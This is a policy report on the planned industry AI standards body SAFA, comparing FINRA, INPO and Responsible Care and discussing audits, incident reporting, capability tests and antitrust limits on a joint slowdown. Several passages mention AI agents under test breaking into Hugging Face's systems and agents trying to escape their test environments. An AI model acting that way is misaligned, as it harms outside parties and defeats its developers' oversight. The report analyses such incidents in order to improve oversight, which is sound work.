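Alpine argued in court that FINRA, a private organisation, was using government power without enough government control. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed in part. It held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through its fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking a review had passed. Under the rules at the time, an expulsion took effect immediately, so a firm could go out of business before any public official looked at its case.

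This was a preliminary ruling about one penalty, and FINRA's hearings could continue. On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's petition. The same day FINRA changed its rules to delay expulsions until the SEC finishes any review, in both ordinary and expedited disciplinary cases. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), a firm gets no delay if it ignored the chance of a hearing or skipped FINRA's own appeals, and the change doesn't affect fines or bars on individuals.

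The wider challenge then failed in the district court in 2026. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims and found that she had no jurisdiction over the other. She reasoned that FINRA is a private body whose rules and penalties the SEC can change, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine planned to appeal. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, called the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled. FINRA had meanwhile cut the repayment order to $802,678, as Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* explains, but still ordered the firm's expulsion.

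The ruling matters most for a compulsory AI standards body. Expulsion from FINRA puts a broker out of business because federal law requires brokers to belong. If the law made a private AI body's approval a condition of selling models in the United States, a court would probably want a public agency to review a ban before it took effect. A voluntary body could expel a lab more freely because the lab could keep selling its models, but expulsion would also hurt the lab less.

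Blocking one model is also a smaller penalty than shutting down a company, and the appeals court treated expulsion differently from FINRA's other sanctions. It is unclear whether the court would treat a blocked release like an expulsion, especially for a lab that depends on one main product. The length of the public agency's review would matter too. If the lab could sell the model in the meantime, a review of several months might outlast most of the model's commercial life. Otherwise, the standards body would have real power over the lab before any official had ruled. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the agency a deadline of a few days or weeks.

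### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the Three Mile Island operators never received the lessons from that incident in a usable form. The presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

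No law requires operators to join INPO, but every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has joined. Insurance makes it hard to stay out. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants against damage, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expects its members to belong to INPO. It also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad evaluation costs an operator money even if nothing goes wrong.

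INPO writes guidelines for running a plant well, usually stricter than the legal minimum, and sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO's own staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. For about two weeks they watch operators and maintenance crews at work, test control-room crews in a simulator, and question managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and discusses the problems with the company's chief executive. It also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from across the industry and shares the lessons, which nobody did properly before 1979.

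*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how peer pressure works among nuclear operators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not publish its grades, but it tells chief executives how the plants compare at their annual meeting. An executive with a poor plant has to face colleagues who know about it and want it to improve, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The companies also have a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator must contribute, with a cap of more than $100 million per reactor.

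Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure from INPO was far more effective after the government shut the plant down. INPO knew about the plant's problems and had criticised them for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed them. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left.

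The NRC also inspects plants itself and keeps inspectors on site. Its staff can read INPO's evaluations, but the public can't. In the 1980s the agency relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough because the law required mandatory training standards, and the NRC issued a binding rule in 1993. As with Alpine, the court allowed a private body to help the public authority but not to replace it.

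### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran better after 1979, and none has melted down since. In 1980 the average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by around 2000 it had fewer than one. Plants produced under 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90 per cent from the early 2000s. Output mainly measures reliability, but a plant with fewer equipment failures also needs its safety systems less often.

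It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and each unplanned shutdown cost a company a lot of money, so reliability would probably have improved somewhat without INPO. Severe accidents are also so rare that a few decades without one is only modest evidence about the risk.

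INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the damage as it grew over several years, so a second inspection is less useful when it covers the same places as the first.

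Even so, INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Sharing failures across plants addressed a known cause of the 1979 accident, and Peach Bottom's executives eventually took INPO's judgement seriously. The evidence is good enough to make INPO worth copying, provided that a public regulator backs the new body. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It also recognised that this would be harder, since oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators and worry more about revealing secrets to competitors. Both difficulties are greater for AI labs.

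### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. Canada's chemical producers launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

The association made participation in the programme a condition of membership. Members had to accept a set of principles and implement six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, transport, workers' health, product safety, and emergency planning with local communities. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, but the public could not see the individual results. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the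 programme's first decade. Companies outside the association did not have to take part.

Unusually, outsiders could check whether the programme worked. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The data are self-reported and have gaps, but members and non-members reported under the same rules. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the register in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to follow several thousand chemical plants until 1996.

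To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more harmful than others. Large plants also usually release more than small ones, so they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit. They then measured how far each plant was above or below that level, and how quickly its position changed.

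Companies that polluted more than others in their sectors were more likely to join. These companies had the most to improve, so their joining was not in itself a failure. But King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to keep effective without explicit penalties. A company could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others, as in the harsher version of the two-lab example.

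The study can't settle cause and effect by itself, because companies chose whether to join, and members may have faced problems that were harder to fix. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their conclusion, drawn from different data and a different method, was similar to King and Lenox's but somewhat harsher.

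The results for accidents were different. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. The codes may have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

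This partly supports Zuckerberg's view that labs already have good reason to be safe. If the same pattern held, an AI standards body without penalties might help labs prevent embarrassing incidents, such as an agent breaking into a customer's systems, but it would do less to slow development.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that the effect weakened after the programme began. This helped the companies but may have hurt everyone else, since companies that no longer suffer from each other's accidents have less reason to press each other to be careful. A standards body could do the same for AI labs by persuading the public that somebody is in charge.

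### Outside certification and who pays the auditor

The American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. An independent auditor now checks that each member has a working management system for safety and the environment. This closed one gap, but the auditor certifies the system, not the amount of pollution, and the company picks and pays the auditor. Both pollution studies cover only years before certification began, so they do not show whether it helped.

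An experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, gives a better idea of what makes outside audits work. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had other inspectors repeat some measurements, and later paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

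Because the researchers chose the group at random, this is stronger evidence about cause than any of the industry comparisons. It is directly relevant to embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have so far picked themselves. Even without a settled definition of safety, a standards body could assign evaluators to labs, pay them from a common fund, and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

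### What an AI body would need

The main differences between the three cases are in the table, with Responsible Care as it stood before outside certification.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nearly every broker that deals with the public, by law | Nobody by law, but insurance makes it hard to stay out | Members of the trade association |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, subject to the SEC | INPO, with experts from the industry | The trade association |
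| Who inspects | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and people from other plants | Each company assessed itself |
| What a violator loses | Money, and possibly the right to do business | Standing with peers, and money through higher premiums | Very little in practice |
| Public authority | The SEC can overrule FINRA | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution law, but not the codes |

FINRA and INPO each work alongside a public authority that can act if they fail. Responsible Care's members had to obey environmental law, but no agency checked whether they kept the extra promises in the programme's codes. A private AI body would start out closer to Responsible Care, because no federal agency licenses frontier models or clearly has the power to stop a training run. The courts provide some outside pressure, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, but mostly after an incident.

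Membership also has to benefit the labs. If no law requires them to join, an AI body could look for others to give them a reason, as the nuclear insurer did for plant operators. Insurers might charge a lab more if it failed an evaluation, cloud providers might refuse to host its models, and large customers, including governments, might buy only from members. Insurance is currently the weakest of these incentives because nobody has good data on how often a frontier model causes a disaster or how much it would cost, whereas nuclear insurers could draw on decades of experience with similar equipment. Even if insurers had to guess at premiums, they could still charge less to labs that let evaluators in.

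Even a large penalty deters little if inspectors rarely catch anyone. In the harsher two-lab example, the penalty must be above 2 for slowing to be the better choice whatever the rival does, assuming a cheating lab always gets caught. If inspectors catch it only 30 per cent of the time, and the lab goes by the average outcome, the penalty must be above about 6.7. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that figure. This is a reason to spend money on access and monitoring before arguing over the size of fines.

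INPO's members also had an unusually strong common interest. An accident at one plant endangered all of them, and in the early years most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by helping a plant in another state. AI labs share a reputation to some extent, and a catastrophe caused by one lab's agents would probably bring strict rules for the rest. But a smaller failure can send customers to a rival, and a lab that believes one company will dominate may not care much about the industry's reputation.

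Competition doesn't have to reduce safety. About half of American reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sell power on the market. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that their safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. However, the NRC and INPO still oversaw those plants, and electricity is the same product whoever makes it. The owners competed mainly to run existing reactors cheaply and without interruption. AI labs compete to build something new first, which rewards them for cutting short the tests that a standards body would demand.

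The speed of change in AI is another problem. INPO can visit a nuclear plant every two years because plants change little between visits. A frontier lab may release several models in that time. An AI body would therefore have to keep staff inside the labs, or at least examine the parts of a lab's operations that change more slowly, such as how it monitors its agents, who can switch off a safeguard, how it isolates its test environments, and what it does after an incident.

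The lack of a settled safety measure is a serious problem for an AI standards body, but such a body could still work. FINRA can usually tell whether a broker took a customer's money, and King and Lenox could count toxic releases using the public register. Nobody can yet count misalignment in the same way. INPO is a more encouraging example because it relied heavily on the judgement of experienced people who knew what a well-run plant looked like. Outside evaluators could similarly judge whether a lab follows good practice before anyone can measure the remaining danger. But the field is so young that its experts may share blind spots, as experts did at Davis-Besse.

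With only a few members, an AI standards body could gather their chief executives in one room, and no lab could hide a poor result among thousands of companies. But expelling a member would do more damage than it does at FINRA, which loses little when it expels a small broker. If five labs contributed equally to the AI body's budget, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its income and leave an important frontier lab unsupervised. The body would do better to rely on penalties that keep the offender inside, such as closer inspection, publication of the findings or a delay to one release. It could also hold several years of fees in reserve, so that no founding member could threaten it by leaving.

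Secrecy would be harder to settle. INPO keeps its evaluations private so that plant workers will admit mistakes, and the NRC protects the public's interest by reading them and inspecting plants itself. If an AI body copied the secrecy without an equivalent of the NRC, the public would have to trust a group of companies to judge each other in private. A compromise would keep individual staff interviews and technical secrets confidential but publish the grades, the serious incidents and the number of problems each lab had left unfixed. Reports of near misses should reach all the labs within days, even if the public version takes longer, because a flaw that lets one lab's agents escape may also exist in another lab's systems.

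None of these bodies had to slow its industry's technical progress. FINRA polices conduct, INPO aims to keep its members' reactors running as much of the year as is safe, and Responsible Care let companies make as much as they could sell. Members gave up some money and freedom, but the safest company could also be the fastest growing. A joint slowdown would require AI labs to give up part of the progress they compete on, so a body enforcing it would probably need stronger penalties and better inspection than any of these three had.

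## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to launch SAFA without a government supervisor, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. Most public information about SAFA comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Other outlets have mainly summarised those reports. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three companies had announced that SAFA had opened.

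### How the talks developed

Staff from the three labs formed a working group after Hassabis published his essay in July, but the labs have not said who belongs to it.

The talks became public only after Amodei's essay of 12 September, but The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported a few days later that they had begun before it. SAFA therefore did not begin as a response to the essay, and its reported design draws more on Hassabis's plan for common tests than on the call for a slowdown.

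On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Washington to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, ETV Bharat reported. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and international standards, according to Stan.

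The next day, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the group's provisional name and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. The White House's draft order had stalled, and the labs had decided to go ahead on their own. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

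A few aggregator sites have since described SAFA as already running, but neither the labs nor any established outlet had confirmed this by early December. Their claim also fits poorly with OpenAI's complaint on 30 November that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable rules, since OpenAI would have learned this from a working SAFA.

### The four reported tasks

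One of SAFA's tasks is to support outside testers who examine models before release. Each tester now negotiates separately with each lab, and the terms vary widely. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, whereas Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. SAFA could write a standard contract that sets how much time testers get, which version of the model they see, how much computing power they can use, and what they may publish. Labs that offered less would have to explain why.

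SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, including what counts as an incident, who must be told and how soon. The definition would affect how many incidents are counted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and OpenAI might count differently. A common rule could distinguish between an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails, one that gets out, and one that damages somebody else's systems, with a shorter reporting deadline for each more serious category.

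Simple totals would still be misleading. Suppose lab A has 50 incidents and its monitors catch 80 per cent of them, while lab B has 100 and catches 20 per cent. Lab A reports 40 and lab B reports 20, so the lab with more incidents and worse monitoring looks twice as safe. SAFA would need to test the monitors too, for example by having auditors stage incidents and count how many the lab notices. Otherwise labs would have an incentive to monitor less carefully.

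The working group also wants SAFA to define how the labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, and to set qualifications for independent auditors. The auditor rules would cover technical skill, financial ties to the labs, and how long an auditing firm's staff must wait before joining a lab the firm has examined.

SAFA may open too late to set the qualifications for the first auditors. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. All three SAFA founders are signatories, so if SAFA opens in early 2027, each will have chosen its auditor by then. SAFA might then have to tell a founder that its auditor doesn't meet the standard, which would be an early test of SAFA's independence.

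### Turning a promise into a standard

A lab that promises to test its models for dangerous hacking ability before release could keep that promise by spending an afternoon on multiple-choice questions. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how SAFA might make the promise checkable.

| | What the standard could require |
|---|---|
| Test | The model, with its safeguards switched off, makes 50 attempts to take over a simulated company network that the lab has never seen |
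| Threshold | One complete takeover |
| Deadline | The auditor gets the results 30 days before release, and before staff start using the model widely inside the lab |
| Record | The exact version of the model, its tools and computing budget, a log of every attempt, and the name of the person who approved the release |

A lab can miss a dangerous capability if it makes too few attempts to elicit it. A model that succeeds one time in ten is dangerous because an attacker can try again. But if the lab makes only ten attempts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the model will fail all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), so even an honest lab could miss the danger. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about half a per cent.

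The computing budget matters for a similar reason, since a model may fail in an hour at a task it could finish in a day. The log has to include abandoned attempts because a lab could otherwise dismiss a successful takeover as a faulty run. The deadline covers internal use because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI. An auditor could repeat some of the attempts to check that the lab reported them accurately.

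The standard also needs a rule for what happens when a model crosses the threshold. It might forbid release until the auditor has tried and failed to get past the safeguards. Without such a rule, the lab could record a takeover, publish the result and still release the model on schedule.

The same method could be used to check a promise about pace. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. To check this, an auditor would need to know exactly when training ended, what counts as capability research, and what the usage logs show. If all three founders adopted the same waiting period, in a form that auditors could check, they would have a modest joint slowdown. The published accounts of SAFA's tasks do not include limits on pace, but its work on voluntary commitments is the most obvious place to add one.

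### Why the labs' own rules don't match

Formal standards usually take a long time to develop. They are written by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed by experts every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). They record practices that an industry has often developed over decades, while AI companies have had about three years. Each company wrote its own safety policy. The first companies published theirs in September 2023, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

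The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at High. At Critical, it also needs them during development, according to a comparison by Future AGI, which sells AI testing tools.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts to reduce it. They cover biological and other weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, and models that resist human control. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a mitigation plan and conducts an internal review. In 2026 Google added a lower set of levels to give earlier warning.

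Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has capability thresholds, but the company has relied more on its risk reports since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Future AGI calls the policy the most prescriptive of the three because it ties each level to specific security and deployment measures, but that description fits the earlier version better than the current one.

| | What counts as dangerous | What it triggers |
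|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An ability that makes severe harm much easier (High) or possible in new ways (Critical) | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | An ability that may raise the risk of severe harm if the company does nothing | A mitigation plan and internal review |
| Anthropic | Abilities such as major help with biological weapons or with automating research, judged together with the safeguards | A risk report, and a delay only under certain conditions, such as a clear lead over rivals |

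OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might be equally worried about a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself, and still respond differently and at different times. OpenAI could classify such a model as Critical, and it delayed Astra over that possibility. Google would have to estimate how much extra harm the model might lead to, which depends on who would use it and how well their targets could defend themselves. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, only a commitment to keep monitoring the ability.

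According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta requires safeguards only when a model has every ability needed for a particular threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act on partial signs of danger. If an attack takes four steps and a model can do three of them, the model falls below Meta's threshold even if a criminal with some skill could do the fourth.

SAFA can't average the three founders' thresholds or pick the strictest, because they measure different things. It would be easier to start by agreeing on how to measure. If every lab ran the same hacking test and reported the results in the same form, outsiders could see the scores at which each lab released its models. SAFA could then set common thresholds based on the results.

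The frameworks have weaknesses that a common test would not fix. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

### Who would join and who might lead

Only the three founders are known to be involved. According to 李, SAFA will write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The founders have not settled the membership rules.

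Meta is absent at least partly by choice, since Zuckerberg opposes common standards. Microsoft is not a founder of SAFA either, though it helped the three founders set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023.

The working group has considered Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar for chief executive. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the Trump administration on AI. Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. In the 1990s she ran the federal standards agency that now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. The group's shortlist for chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor who co-hosts a podcast with David Sacks. The list is politically careful because it includes people whom either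 party might listen to.

It is unclear how far the search for candidates has gone. ETV Bharat and Asianet Newsable both summarise the same report by The Information, but ETV Bharat says the companies approached Krishnan and contacted Prabhakar, while Asianet Newsable says only that the group considered them. 李's fuller account adds that the group had not formally approached some of the people on its lists, and that some may no longer be under consideration. It is safer to say that the group considered them until a candidate or a lab confirms an approach.

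The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and METR examines two of SAFA's founders. Christiano would have ties to OpenAI, one of the founders, and to CAISI, whose work SAFA might duplicate. The field is so small that banning all such ties would exclude many of the best people. SAFA could instead publish the conflicts and keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

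### What the founders have not settled

The working group is divided over whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run extra evaluations, Asianet Newsable reports. Nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

Other industries often keep these jobs apart. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, writes standards but leaves certification to separate firms, which other bodies check. Under its four reported tasks, SAFA would both write standards and check auditors. If it also tested models, it would be evaluating its own funders and competing for work with the auditors it supervises. But if there are too few good testers, an institution with a large shared budget could build expertise that small non-profits can't afford.

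A sensible compromise would leave tests that need secret information about weapons or cyberattacks to CAISI, which can work with other government agencies. SAFA could focus on how a lab's agents behave and whether its monitors work. The two should also accept each other's results where their tests overlap, so that labs don't waste time repeating the same test.

SAFA would overlap with the Frontier Model Forum too. The forum already identifies best practices, supports standards development, funds research, and helps companies and governments share information. SAFA's founders could have tried to give the forum stronger powers instead, but Meta is a member, so they would probably have had to win over Zuckerberg. Starting a new body with three labs avoids that but leaves Meta out.

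The labs have said nothing publicly about SAFA's voting rules. If each founder has one vote and two are enough to pass a rule, two labs could write one that mainly hurts the third. If all three must agree, any one of them can block a rule, and the standards will tend towards whatever the least willing founder accepts. Adding four independent members to the three founders would give the independents a majority, as Hassabis wanted for his version. But the founders would still have influence through their funding unless they committed it several years in advance.

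SAFA's penalties are just as uncertain, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. This is the most important gap for a joint slowdown, because a lab in the harsher version of the two-lab example will race unless cheating brings a penalty. If the founders won't agree to financial penalties, they could at least let SAFA publish a finding that a member broke a standard without asking that member first.

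### Rules written for absent rivals

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times reports that he objects to the prospect of a few companies drafting the rules, deciding who else has a say, and protecting themselves in the process. 李 reports that some in the industry similarly worry that SAFA could create a new barrier to entry and that developers of open models would struggle to help write its standards.

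A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. If government buyers, insurers or cloud companies start to ask for SAFA's approval, a developer that had no say in the rules will have to follow them or lose business. This weakens the founders' best reply, which is that SAFA would be voluntary and would at first evaluate only a few very capable models. The founders plan to bring in other companies once those companies' models are capable enough, but by then the founders would have written the rules.

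The wording of a safety standard can determine whether open and closed models pass it. Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at hacking. The closed lab runs its model on its own computers, where it can filter requests and ban customers who misuse the model. The open developer can publish the same filters, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Testing with the filters on would pass both models, although the open one is not safe, while testing with the filters off would fail both, although the closed lab may have the danger under control.

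The fairest rule would test each model in the form an attacker could get. Open-weight models would then reach the limit at a lower level of ability, which would be a commercial disadvantage but would reflect a real difference in risk. A rule requiring every developer to be able to cut off any user would be much worse, because it would exclude all open-weight models, even harmless ones, and the founders could still present it as a safety measure.

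The unauthorised hacking of summer 2026 also gives Gomez's suspicion some support, because it involved closed models under test that two of SAFA's founders had developed. If SAFA's first standards concentrated on open releases and said little about what labs do internally, the founders would appear to be regulating their competitors before themselves. Starting with internal testing and monitoring would put most of the early burden on the founders, because they run the most capable unreleased models.

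SAFA could publish its drafts, answer comments from non-members, and give open-model developers and smaller companies seats on the committees that write the tests. Its independent directors could set the level at which a model comes under the rules, so that no founder could choose a level that exempts its own weaker products but covers a rival's. A small group of competitors making rules together may also run into antitrust law, and an open process would probably reduce that risk.

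### Does another body add anything?

李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that groups like SAFA solve much. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

Skeptics have reason to doubt the planned authority, because the Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments were both in place well before the incidents of 2026 and did not prevent them. A new organisation with the same members and no penalties might produce more documents of the same kind.

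SAFA would add to existing efforts if it does what the working group reportedly wants. The forum shares good practice but doesn't qualify auditors, and the Seoul companies each chose their own thresholds. A common hacking test with a fixed number of attempts and an outside auditor would make labs' results comparable, even if SAFA never punished anyone. It might also prevent honest mistakes, such as concluding that a model is safe after too few attempts.

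SAFA's auditor rules could also become more useful if Congress acts. Two of the main AI bills circulating in early December, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations to evaluate models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That regulator would need qualified evaluators quickly. If SAFA had already worked out how to train and check them, the government could adopt the parts that worked and replace the founders' control with its own.

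The danger is that the labs use SAFA to argue that no law is needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for federal rules, so it would be awkward for them to argue this openly, but their lobbyists could still point to SAFA whenever a strong bill came up. The founders could reduce suspicion of this by stating in SAFA's charter that its standards are a minimum and that members will not cite them as a reason to block stricter laws.

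## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

SAFA's founders compete for the same customers, so American antitrust law applies to any agreement among them. They have considerable freedom to share safety information and write common tests, but much less to agree to the limits on progress that Amodei called for in September. He asked the government for an antitrust exception.

### The rule against restraints of trade

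Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, so it applies only to agreements. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed pretraining by six weeks in November, so section 1 did not apply. OpenAI could have read the announcement and chosen to wait as well without making an agreement. But if Amodei and Altman had arranged the same delay by phone, that would have been an agreement between competitors, even with an identical effect on the public.

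Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by their effects, using a test called the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. These cases often take years, and plaintiffs usually lose.

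Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever their effects or the companies' motives. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement.

An ordinary cartel limits output to raise prices. A joint delay by AI labs can hurt customers in a similar way, even though labs don't sell a fixed number of models. Suppose three labs would each have released a better model in March for $20 a month, but agree to wait until May. A subscriber pays $40 for two more months of the older model, and no lab loses customers to a rival that released first.

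Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks courts might condemn a formal pause agreement outright. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits among competitors are ordinarily illegal per se. The case also offers the labs some hope, because the Court went on to apply the rule of reason, since college football can't exist unless rival teams agree on some rules. But the Court still struck down the limit on televised games, and the labs would struggle to argue that frontier models can't exist without a joint slowdown when they have sold such models for years without one.

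Breaking section 1 can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for plain cartels. Customers can sue for three times their loss, and a court can make any one of the companies pay the full amount. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts. In the harsher version of the two-lab example, a lab slows only if racing brings a penalty. If the slowdown agreement were illegal, a lab that broke it could refuse to pay that penalty.

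### Why safety is a weak defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers into cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

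The case for a joint slowdown relies on much the same argument, and the Court has kept its position since. In 1986 it ruled against dentists who had jointly withheld X-rays from insurers, supposedly to protect patients. In 2021 it rejected the argument that college sports deserve special treatment because they serve social goals beyond competition.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. The difference in scale is real, but a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court didn't make an exception for that.

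The labs would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has written that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He also invokes the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate collaboration. For example, three labs that build a common hacking test can agree not to train their models on its secret tasks, because the test would otherwise be useless. The doctrine supports a general slowdown much less, because the test would work without one.

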